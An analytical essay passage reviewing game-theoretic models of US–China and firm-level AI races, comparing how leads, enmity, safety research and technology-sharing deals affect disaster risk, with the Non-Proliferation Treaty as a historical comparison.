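A lead still makes the race safer, but it no longer fully replaces an agreement. The laggard is about equally careless at every lead in the table. With a lead of 0.8, the laggard still wins 22 percent of the time, and all the remaining risk comes from those wins. The leader would make concessions to remove that risk. A small lead makes the agreement more valuable to the leader than it would be at parity, because the leader has a better chance of winning the prize.

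The laggard loses interest in the agreement. With a lead of 0.8, it would win only 2 percent of the time under the agreement, so it prefers to keep racing and hope for luck. If this version is closer to the truth, a state with a large lead may still want a deal that its rival doesn't.

The leader's own care protects it even less if the loser can also cause a disaster. The United States, which lost the race to launch the first satellite, had a failed launch in December 1957 before its first success. If every such attempt is dangerous, both competitors' precautions matter, whoever wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes riskier as the loser's precautions have more effect on the chance of disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and takes less care, and the loser tends to be the less careful of the two.

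Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical cases in support of the basic pattern. Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans, who were close behind, then hurried and launched their own satellite within four months. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but stayed out of a race in which they were plainly far behind. These cases fit the model but don't test it. States that forgo nuclear weapons also get civilian technology in return and avoid retaliation, so the gap may not have been what kept Argentina and Brazil out. North Korea was also far behind but built a bomb anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its high enmity.

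### The laggard that gambles

Stafford and colleagues built their model around rivals of that sort. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It also decides in each period whether to wait or to deploy the technology, and how powerful a version to deploy:

- At level 1, a state can deploy only a basic version, which it doesn't yet understand well.
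- At level 2, it can deploy an advanced version that it doesn't understand well, or the basic version, which it now does.
- At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a shared disaster or fail harmlessly. If it fails harmlessly, the race continues. If both states deploy at once, the more powerful version gets the first chance to succeed, and a coin toss decides the order if they are equally powerful. Winning is worth 0, losing −η and disaster −1. These payoffs are the earlier scale shifted down by 1.

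Deployment here means using the technology to gain an advantage over the rival. The disaster might start when an AI adviser misreads intelligence, concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. Stafford and colleagues cite Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expect such errors to be most common just after AI makes something new possible, and rarer with experience. In the model, a given version of the technology therefore becomes safer as a state learns more.

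In one illustration, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a level 2 state that settles for the basic version has a 1 percent chance. Knowledge grows slowly, with a 1 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. Suppose also that the basic version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, by victory or by disaster. A laggard at level 1 that deploys it then has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A level 2 state that deploys it has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.

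If the laggard gambles, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent risk of disaster. It will probably lose if it waits, so it compares both outcomes with defeat. If η is 0.9, winning is 0.9 better than defeat and disaster is only 0.1 worse. The expected gain from winning is 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 and the expected loss from disaster is 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011, so the laggard gambles. If η is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.015 and the expected loss is 0.055, so it waits. A weak laggard waits even when η is 0.9. If the basic version had only a 1 percent chance of winning, the expected gain would be 0.009, less than the expected loss of 0.011.

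Let w be the chance that the basic version ends the race and R the laggard's risk of disaster. Ignoring the laggard's chance of catching up, it gambles when

η·w > R.

Enmity and capability can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point. A laggard with greater enmity will risk deploying a less capable technology, but deploying one that can't win is never worthwhile when enmity is at most 1.

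If both states are instead at level 2, each has an even chance of winning when both wait, so each has an expected payoff of −η/2. Deploying carefully, which carries a risk r of 1 percent, is better than waiting only if η·w > 2r. Below that threshold, neither state deploys before mastering the technology, and the race carries no risk. Above it, both states in this example deploy the basic version carefully.

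Solving the model with these numbers gives the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster. In the third row, w is 12 percent instead of 14.

| Enmity | Laggard's chance of winning with each attempt | Risk with leader at level 2, laggard at level 1 | Risk if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 41% | 6.8% |

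The total in the bottom row is so high because the laggard tries again in every period until the race ends. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands, and the risk falls by five-sixths.

But Stafford and colleagues also find that the race is safer with a gap than with a tie when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. This holds in the second and third rows, because only the leader is deploying and it has more time to reach level 3 before anything goes wrong. The difference there is less than a tenth of a percentage point, though it is larger when enmity is so low that the leader waits too. In this example, the danger of a frustrated laggard matters far more than the benefit of a gap.

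Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly and don't want to be caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind is tempted to take a short cut. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found somewhat similar behaviour in a laboratory game, where players who fell behind tended to make more unsafe choices.

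The result still holds if a disaster harms only the state that causes it or if there are more than two competitors, and it largely holds if no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. However, Stafford and colleagues assume that disaster is worse than defeat for both sides. Where several equilibria are possible, they also always take the one with the lowest risk, so real states could face more risk than the model predicts. In the model, safety research can also lead states to deploy versions they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

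### Why the two models disagree

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can always prevent the laggard from building anything, and it knows the highest level of safety at which it can still do this. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the leader can't prevent the laggard from deploying. Its lead lets it deploy a stronger version first, but that version usually fails to end the race, and then the laggard can deploy. The laggard's chance of success with its own technology doesn't depend on how much the leader knows.

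The subversion case of Roussel and colleagues lies between the two. The better performer usually wins, but a state can only race or pause. The leader can't reduce its safety just enough to discourage the laggard from racing, so when the leader pauses, the laggard races.

The models also differ on what a laggard gains by catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it gains capability, which leaves the leader less room for caution. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it gains understanding, which cuts the risk of the version it was about to deploy from 11 percent to 1 percent. In practice, a state that gets more chips or steals a finished model becomes more capable without necessarily learning how to control what it has. A state that does the research itself is more likely to gain both capability and understanding. The first model is therefore a better guide to the effects of chip sales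 and theft, and the second to the effects of shared knowledge.

Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the laggard in their model never drops out. If a laggard gave up once it was far enough behind, they would expect both sides to cut the most corners when it was close to giving up, because a little extra effort could then decide the race.

### Should the leader help its rival or hold it back?

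If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the leader should hold its rival back until the lead equals η, after which a bigger lead adds nothing. The laggard also benefits from being further behind. With η at 0.8, its payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.20 as the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.8, because it would lose either way and the larger lead makes the winner safer. Sharing technology narrows the lead, but it may also build trust. A leader that gives away half its lead must also halve enmity just to keep the race as safe as it was.

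In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the answer depends on the rival. With the numbers above and η at 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is −0.08 if it keeps its lead and −0.30 if the laggard catches up, so it is better off staying ahead. With η at 0.9 and a capable laggard, the payoffs are −0.51 and −0.49, so the leader is slightly better off giving up its lead. It would do better still by pushing the laggard out of the race, because it could then wait until it had mastered the technology and get the full payoff of 0.

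A moderate lead over a capable enemy is thus the worst of the three positions. Export controls that slow a hostile rival without stopping it could leave the leader worse off than if it had left the rival alone, because a rival that was cautious when the two were level could become reckless once it fell behind.

Stafford and colleagues consider the same choice for middle powers watching the United States and China. If the laggard is about to gamble, these countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating this as general advice. It may be better to build institutions that reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to persuade both sides not to deploy.

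We can also use their model to value an agreement that would bind both states not to deploy until one of them has mastered the technology. Compared with the race, this agreement would be worth the following to the leader, or to either state in a tie.

| Enmity | Two level states | Leader with a capable laggard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

At moderate enmity, the agreement would hurt a state with a lead, because the wait would give the laggard time to catch up and cut the leader's chance of winning from 91 percent to 75 percent. At high enmity, the same lead makes the agreement about seven times as valuable as it would be in a tie, because the agreement removes a 41 percent risk of disaster. The laggard would gain too, by 0.16, so both sides have reason to sign, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement. If the laggard caught up during the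 wait, either state could do better by breaking the agreement and deploying the basic version first.

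## When would a leader slow down and let its rival catch up?

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, an agreement to wait becomes more fragile once the laggard catches up. Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, the laggard has reason to hold back only once it has caught up, so a leader that wants mutual restraint has to give up its lead.

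The paper responds to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asks AI companies to build no faster than safety work can keep up with. The paper models two firms that care only about profit.

### A race against safety research

Each player chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A player that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. The frontier is the higher of the two players' capabilities.

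The safety threshold is the level of capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle. Safety research raises it at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the players do. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a developer that is racing.

There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both players' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on how far the frontier is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up. A laggard can race to catch up without adding any risk, because it doesn't move the frontier.

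Each player's profit at any moment is

e^(α · own capability − β · rival's capability).

Each player's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both players gain if they advance together. Players discount future profits at rate r.

### The pacing strategy

Fudenberg and Koh call their cooperative strategy pacing. The laggard races until it catches up with the leader. Meanwhile, the leader slows to speed g if it is on the threshold and stops if it is above it. Once the players are level and safety has caught up, both advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. But the leader keeps racing if its lead is too large or the frontier is too far above the threshold.

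Until the laggard catches up, every step raises its profit at no risk. Once it has caught up, another step would push the frontier above the threshold and expose it to the same disaster as its rival. It could still take the lead, but its rival would try to catch up.

Whether pacing works depends on how dangerous a race would be. The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting on the threshold worth exactly as much to the players. Their main theorem says that if the effective hazard is low, the players race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. The two cutoffs are

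(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two equally capable players that race with two that keep pace. Racing increases capability faster by 1 − g, and joint progress raises profits at rate α − β, so racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this cutoff, the extra profit is worth the risk.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not the leader slows down, so β does not affect the cutoff. Slowing down costs the leader (1 − g)α in profit growth, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds this loss.

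These strategies depend only on the players' current positions, so neither side punishes the other for what it did earlier. Adding a threat to race forever after any breach would not change the minimum effective hazard that two level players on the threshold need for lasting restraint, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff.

Cooperation isn't always safe, either. If α is large enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, both players can do better by taking turns racing ahead than by pacing, but this form of cooperation carries a risk that pacing avoids.

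### A leader with a small lead

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2, β is 1 and r is 3. The hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9. This is between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

The paper gives no unit of time. If one unit is 30 years, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the effective hazard is 3 percent a year and the cutoffs are 1.7 and 3.3 percent.

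Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead, Δ, of 0.1, or three years of racing. If it slows to half speed while the laggard races, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time, or six years. The slowdown's value to the leader depends on what the laggard does next. Payoffs are total discounted profits divided by the leader's initial profit.

| What happens | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| The leader slows, and both keep pace once level | 0.3699 |
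| The leader never slows, and both race | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows, but the laggard keeps racing once level, so the leader races too | 0.3396 |

If the rival always races, slowing down wastes the lead and lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5 percent. If the rival instead matches the slower pace once it has caught up, the leader's payoff rises by about 7 percent. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees more than a 17 percent chance that the rival will match its pace.

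The leader needs far less confidence here than a state did in some of the earlier one-shot examples, because this leader can reverse its decision. Both players have the same top speed, so the laggard can catch up but can't pass a leader that starts racing again. In the "subversion" case of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard that races while the leader pauses can win outright.

The leader's position also explains why fear of disaster gives the leader a reason to slow down here but not in Tan's model, where the harm from a disaster cancels out of the decision. Fudenberg and Koh's leader controls the frontier, so slowing down removes the risk until the laggard catches up. If two players are level and one keeps racing, the other's pause makes nobody safer.

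### What a larger lead does

A larger lead gives the leader more power to make the race safe but makes it less willing to use that power. Solving the example for other leads, with the leader still on the threshold, gives the following gains over a race.

| Lead | Leader's gain from pacing | Laggard's gain from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.3 | −0.1% | 62% |

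A leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather race forever than slow down. Slowing down would mean a long period in which the laggard advances at full speed and reduces the leader's profits, and the safe world at the end would come too late to make up for it. The laggard's gain rises with the size of the lead, because it gets both safety and a chance to close a larger gap.

A lead makes this form of cooperation less valuable to the leader and more valuable to the laggard. A large lead also reduced the leader's interest in an agreement in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but there the leader could already be safe without one. In this model, a large lead leaves the danger in place, and the leader accepts it because removing it would mean a greater loss. With a lead of 0.3, the laggard would gain so much that it could easily compensate the leader for its tiny loss. However, the model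 includes no means of payment, and a promise to pay later would run into the usual commitment problem, since the laggard could break it.

### When it is too late to stop

The distance above the threshold matters as much as the lead. The next table shows the probability of disaster before safety catches up if the frontier stands still. It also shows the largest lead at which the leader in the example prefers stopping at once to racing forever.

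| Frontier's distance above the threshold | Chance of disaster during the wait | Largest lead at which the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 96% | Races even when level |

Players give up on caution once their technology becomes dangerous enough. At a distance of 0.7, they would probably not survive the wait, so they prefer to earn what they can first. A leader that intends to slow down eventually therefore has good reason to do so while the frontier is still close to what safety research can handle.

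Even then, the best plan may be to race first and pause later. The leader's lead doesn't shrink while it races, and if safety is advancing quickly, a short sprint doesn't take the leader much further above the threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's second example, where g is 0.9, the leader starts above the threshold, races for a while and then stops. The laggard catches up before safety arrives, both wait, and then they keep pace together. The effective hazard in that example is just above the upper cutoff, so a leader may sprint even when racing forever isn't an equilibrium.

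A leader would sprint and then pause only if danger builds up gradually. If the hazard jumped to its full level as soon as the frontier crossed the threshold, a leader past that threshold would either stop at once or never stop. Gradual danger makes the leader's intentions harder for a rival to judge, because until it pauses, a leader that plans to do so behaves just like one that doesn't.

### Faster safety research and patience

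Faster safety research makes a race less dangerous, which encourages racing, but it also means that a player gives up less by keeping pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, provided that the hazard doesn't rise at an increasing rate with distance. If g in the first example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.26, but the upper cutoff falls further, from 1 to 0.2, so unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

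However, safety research doesn't always end the race. Players still race if the hazard grows slowly enough with distance, even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing developer.

A more patient leader is more willing to slow down because the worst of the danger comes late. In the first example, a race between level players who start on the threshold has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster within 0.66 units of time, or about 20 years. A player with a discount rate of 10 percent a year doesn't care much about what happens after that. If the discount rate falls to 6.7 percent a year, the effective hazard rises to 1.12, above the upper cutoff, and a leader on the threshold would slow down even against a rival that always races. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would make no difference to the cutoffs.

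### Would states behave this way?

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, and in one respect states should find pacing easier than firms do. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who also counted the losses to society would be more willing to hold back. A government has more reason than a company to count the deaths of its own citizens.

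Unequal stakes make pacing harder, because restraint has to be worthwhile for both sides. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and g is 0.5. A state with an α of 2 and a β of 1 is willing to keep pace, because its lower cutoff is 0.5. If AI progress is worth more to its rival, with an α of 3, the rival's lower cutoff is 1 and it prefers to race. Different beliefs about the hazard also make pacing harder. If one state thinks the hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4, the second will keep racing after it catches up. If the first state foresees this, it won't slow down.

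The model has no separate measure of enmity, η, and the closest thing to it is β, the harm that a rival's progress does. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the original example increases level players' gain from pacing from 16 to 21 percent, because each suffers more from the other's progress in a race. But it also reduces the largest lead that a leader on the threshold would give up, from 0.29 to 0.23. Hostile states may therefore be able to keep a truce once they are level, but find it harder to become level.

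The model also assumes that both players have the same safety threshold, so a laggard can race towards it harmlessly. That assumption is more doubtful for states. If the leader keeps its safety methods secret, the laggard may not know how to control systems that the leader could handle, and the leader's slowdown would no longer guarantee a safe period.

The race in the model also has no end. Players earn profits throughout, and one that loses its lead can keep competing. Donald Trump described a different kind of race in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a slowdown by saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. If he is right, or if Washington merely believes he is, a leader has far more to lose by giving up its lead than it does in the model. The same is true if the laggard could develop faster than the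 leader after catching up, because the leader could no longer easily reverse its decision to slow down. Pacing also becomes harder if the states can hide their progress from each other.

### A rival that does not fear disaster

A laggard that doesn't fear disaster will never keep pace, so only the upper cutoff matters to the leader. In the first example, the effective hazard is below that cutoff, so the leader races.

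It is hard to tell in advance whether a laggard is of this kind. In the model, cautious and reckless laggards both race until they are level, so China's efforts to catch up don't show that it would refuse to hold back later. Its official statements are mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, wants AI development monitored because the technology may go beyond human control. The state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the American companies' call for a slowdown as an attempt to hinder China's progress, but said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. These statements suggest that China has some fear of disaster, but they don't show how strong that fear is.

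How much doubt can cooperation survive? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a related model in which stopping is permanent and each player thinks the other may be a type that never stops. Each also learns of the other's decision to stop only after a delay. In one of their examples, with an average delay of two units of time, the results depend on how likely each player thinks it is that the other is rational:

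- Below about 9 percent, both race until disaster strikes.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. At 50 percent, two rational players have at most a 4 percent chance of both racing forever.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing in that example. In the pacing example, two level players gain only 16 percent by keeping pace instead of racing. How much trust two states need therefore depends heavily on how bad they think the race would be.

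### Who should slow down first?

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader slows down first, and the laggard is free to catch up before anyone expects restraint from it. American advocates of a slowdown have a different order in mind. Amodei, for example, would keep the American restrictions on chip sales. In the article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing on such terms. Her question is even harder to answer in the model, because a laggard that can't catch up never reaches the position in which it would choose to hold back.

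In other models, the laggard has a reason to slow down sooner. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one in which a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer pace leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. A LessWrong post, *pause from behind losing heroically*, describes a strategy in which the laggard pauses first. In its model, two actors race to superintelligence, and whoever finishes first either gains complete control of the world or loses control of its AI, which kills everyone. Pausing makes loss of control less likely. Under some conditions, the laggard does best to pause and prove to the leader that it has done so. Under further conditions, the leader's best response is to pause too, since it can now take more care without losing its lead.

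That strategy suits a race for a single prize, where a laggard that expects to lose gives up little by stopping and may improve its own chance of survival. It makes less sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the laggard gains more with every step and adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. Which model better fits China's position depends on whether AI's value to Beijing lies mainly in winning the race or in benefits it can get even in second place.

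## When does it pay a leader to trade technology for a rival's restraint?

If Beijing values AI partly for benefits it can get in second place, a leader could supply those benefits in return for China giving up on first place. Stafford and Trager model a deal of this kind in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research and relies on technology the leader shares. The leader continues at full speed and keeps its lead, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy it slows down until its lead is gone.

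### The race and the deal

Two states make discoveries in AI, each of which builds on the one before. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has some chance of producing a discovery and a separate chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. One of the discoveries will be transformative AI, which changes the balance of power, but nobody knows in advance which one. The first state to reach it wins the race. In every later period, the winner gets a benefit and the loser suffers a loss. The lead, Δ, is the number of discoveries the leader has that the laggard lacks.

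An ordinary discovery also earns a state b per period if only that state has it, or b/2 if both states have it. A leader that gives its rival an old discovery therefore loses half of its income from that discovery.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the lead never changes. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently. Abraham and colleagues use the same punishment, known as a grim trigger. The leader doesn't have to share anything when it reaches transformative AI, because the race is then over.

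The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Failures happen half as often because one state is doing research instead of two.

The deal is less ambitious than a pause. It doesn't slow the leader, and in the model transformative AI never causes a disaster, so the deal prevents only accidents on the way to transformative AI. Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a competitor would also face less pressure to neglect safety, but they leave this out of the model.

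### A lead can be too small or too large

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. For each state doing research, every state loses an average of 0.25 per period to failures. Winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing it is worth -4. Both states discount the future by 5 percent per period.

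With these numbers, the model shows how much each side gains by keeping the deal rather than breaking it. The leader's gain is measured just after it makes a discovery, when it is most tempted to keep everything for itself.

| Lead | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
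| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

Both sides keep a deal to trade technology for restraint only when the lead is 2. With a lead of 1, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. With a lead of 3 or more, the leader would rather race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Giving the laggard an old discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period forever, a discounted loss of 9.0 regardless of the size of the lead. In return, the laggard stays out of the race, which is worth 12.3 to a leader that is one discovery ahead, 9.8 to one that is two ahead and 8.5 to one that is three ahead. This benefit shrinks as the lead grows because the leader would probably win anyway. The leader therefore gains from the trade when it is one or two discoveries ahead, but loses when it is three ahead.

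A leader three discoveries ahead would still gain from cooperation if a court could enforce the deal. Signing would then be worth 9.8 more to the leader than racing. The gain would be 16.6 with a lead of 1 and 6.7 with an enormous lead, so a larger lead makes cooperation less valuable to the leader but never worthless. Without enforcement, the deal fails at a lead of 3 because the leader would break it as soon as it made its next discovery, and the laggard knows this.

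### Why higher stakes can help

A deal can become impossible when less depends on the race. Stafford and Trager repeat the example with a cost of losing of 1 instead of 4, and find that no size of lead makes a deal work for both sides. The laggard would accept even if it were only one discovery behind, but the leader has less to fear from a race and would refuse. Keeping the laggard out is worth 7.8 to the leader with a lead of 1, and less with a larger lead, while each discovery it hands over still lowers its payoff by 9.0.

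The difference between winning and losing, which is 5 per period in the first example and 2 in the second, corresponds to enmity, η, in the earlier models. Enmity mostly made cooperation harder in those models, but here it also gives the leader a reason to keep its promises.

Higher stakes don't make a deal possible at every lead, though. They move the workable lead upwards. With the other numbers unchanged, a deal works only at a lead of 1 if losing costs 2, only at a lead of 2 if losing costs 4, and only at a lead of 3 if losing costs 8. The more a state fears defeat, the further behind it has to be before it will stop trying to win. (At some values in between, such as 2.5, no lead works, because the states can't be a fraction of a discovery apart.)

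If China is only slightly behind the United States and both governments consider the race decisive, the model suggests that China would refuse the deal, however much the United States wanted it. But nobody knows how many months of work a "discovery" in the model represents, so we can't tell whether the actual gap is too small for a deal.

### How much ordinary AI is worth

A laggard might keep researching even if it had no hope of winning, because the benefits of ordinary discoveries justify the research. How a leader should treat a distant laggard depends on how large those benefits are. With the numbers in the first example, the possibilities are as follows.

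| Benefit of an ordinary discovery per period (b) | How the states can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | A laggard that is far enough behind accepts a deal, and the leader keeps it however large its lead |
| 0.50 to 1.03 | A deal works only if the lead is neither too small nor too large |
| Above 1.03 | They can't, whatever the lead |

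The first threshold is the value of b above which research benefits a distant laggard. Such a laggard discovers only things the leader already knows, so each discovery earns it b/2 per period, worth 9.5b after discounting. With a 40 percent chance of a discovery, a period of research brings in 3.8b on average. It costs 1 plus 0.25 in expected failures, so it is worthwhile only if b is above 0.33.

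Between 0.33 and 0.50, the laggard would keep researching if the leader gave it nothing. The leader will share technology to prevent the laggard's accidents, not because it fears losing. Above 0.50, preventing those accidents is no longer worth the income the leader gives up by sharing. A leader that is far ahead then prefers to tolerate the laggard's recklessness, and a deal is possible only if the laggard is close enough to threaten its lead.

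Stafford and Trager call the pattern in the first two rows the Hopeless Laggard effect, and they prove that it holds under certain conditions. They support the Goldilocks effect partly with numerical calculations, which suggest that it appears when discoveries come quickly, each has only a small chance of being transformative, the stakes are high and ordinary AI is moderately valuable.

A government that expects AI to transform its economy has good reason to continue research even when it is far behind. The common advice to get so far ahead that the rival gives up therefore makes sense only if ordinary AI isn't worth much.

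### Why technology can work where money fails

Sharing technology a little at a time in return for a laggard's restraint fails when the laggard can foresee the last transfer. Suppose the laggard would drop out of the race at a lead of 5, so the leader would stop sharing at that point. At a lead of 4, the leader's next discovery will end the transfers. If the leader has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, the laggard can expect only two or three more transfers, so it may do better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader can predict this, so it has no reason to share at a lead of 3 either. The same reasoning applies at each smaller lead, so the deal fails from the start.

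If the chance of a discovery is only 1 percent per period, the payments at a lead of 4 will continue for an average of 100 periods, and the laggard may well accept them. Stafford and Trager find cases in which paying works, including some in which sharing technology doesn't. Money also has an advantage if something unexpected happens, because the laggard has fallen further behind in the meantime and is less likely to rejoin the race.

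When ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away, sharing technology secures a rival's restraint and money does not. If the leader pays money, rapid progress soon leaves the laggard too far behind to be a threat. Sharing keeps the lead the same, so the laggard can still threaten to race again.

A leader could also let the laggard use its AI over the internet without explaining how it works. Stafford and Trager mention this option but don't model it. It would probably work more like money than like shared technology, since the laggard would learn little and the leader could cut off access once it was far enough ahead.

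### What if one side can cheat in secret?

In the model so far, each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also study two versions in which one state can't.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive technology from the leader. The laggard may reach transformative AI first if the research succeeds, and is no further behind than before if it fails. But it can't make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, so for now it pays for research that brings in no income. A failure would also expose the secret programme and end the deal.

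For some values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader refuses to share anything. For others, the laggard stays honest even though nobody is checking. It has little reason to cheat if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or if failures are common or damaging. In some cases it would stay honest even if it could never be caught, because it would rather save the money and accept the leader's old discoveries.

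In the second version, the laggard can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so it can't demand something in return for each one. Instead, the leader delivers one discovery at regular intervals. Bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to deliver, and the deal then collapses because the laggard can't tell an unlucky leader from a dishonest one. For example, if the leader starts one discovery ahead, has a 40 percent chance of making another in each period and must deliver one every three periods, there is a 5 percent chance that it will have nothing to deliver at the second deadline. Stafford and Trager still find that such deals can work if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their benefits are moderate and each has only a small chance of being transformative.

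These results show that a deal doesn't always need inspectors, but they don't cover cases where both sides can cheat in secret, which is closer to what the United States and China would face. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because a state would have to hire people and acquire resources. They also argue that the leader can't profit commercially from a discovery while hiding it. This second argument is less reassuring if the most valuable use of a discovery is to speed up the leader's own research, which it can do in secret.

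The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty this kind of deal?

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries can now build a bomb, but only nine have.

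By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the states that had the weapons. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers revised their draft, the negotiators added provisions on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

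Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close enough to building a bomb to worry them. Most other countries were far enough away that they preferred help with nuclear energy to pursuing a bomb.

Dane Swango disputed this account in 2014, and *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviewed his evidence along with other new histories. Swango argued that the United States gave up little by accepting Article IV, since it was already sharing civilian technology and continued to do so. It could also share with countries that refused to join, so a country didn't have to sign to get help. The offer appealed mainly to countries without nuclear technology, which worried Washington least. The countries that could have built a bomb already had the technology, and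 some of them were suppliers who feared they would lose their commercial advantage if they had to share.

The treaty's wording partly supports Swango. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes that several governments wanted specific obligations to hand over information and materials, but the negotiators rejected them. The treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" is much weaker than a commitment to share one discovery for every new one.

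Stafford and Trager reply that even if Washington didn't intend a trade, the have-nots insisted on the promise before they would accept the treaty. This convincingly explains why the treaty passed, but is less convincing about why countries complied. In the model, a laggard holds back only if it would otherwise lose the leader's help, and that condition was largely missing in 1968.

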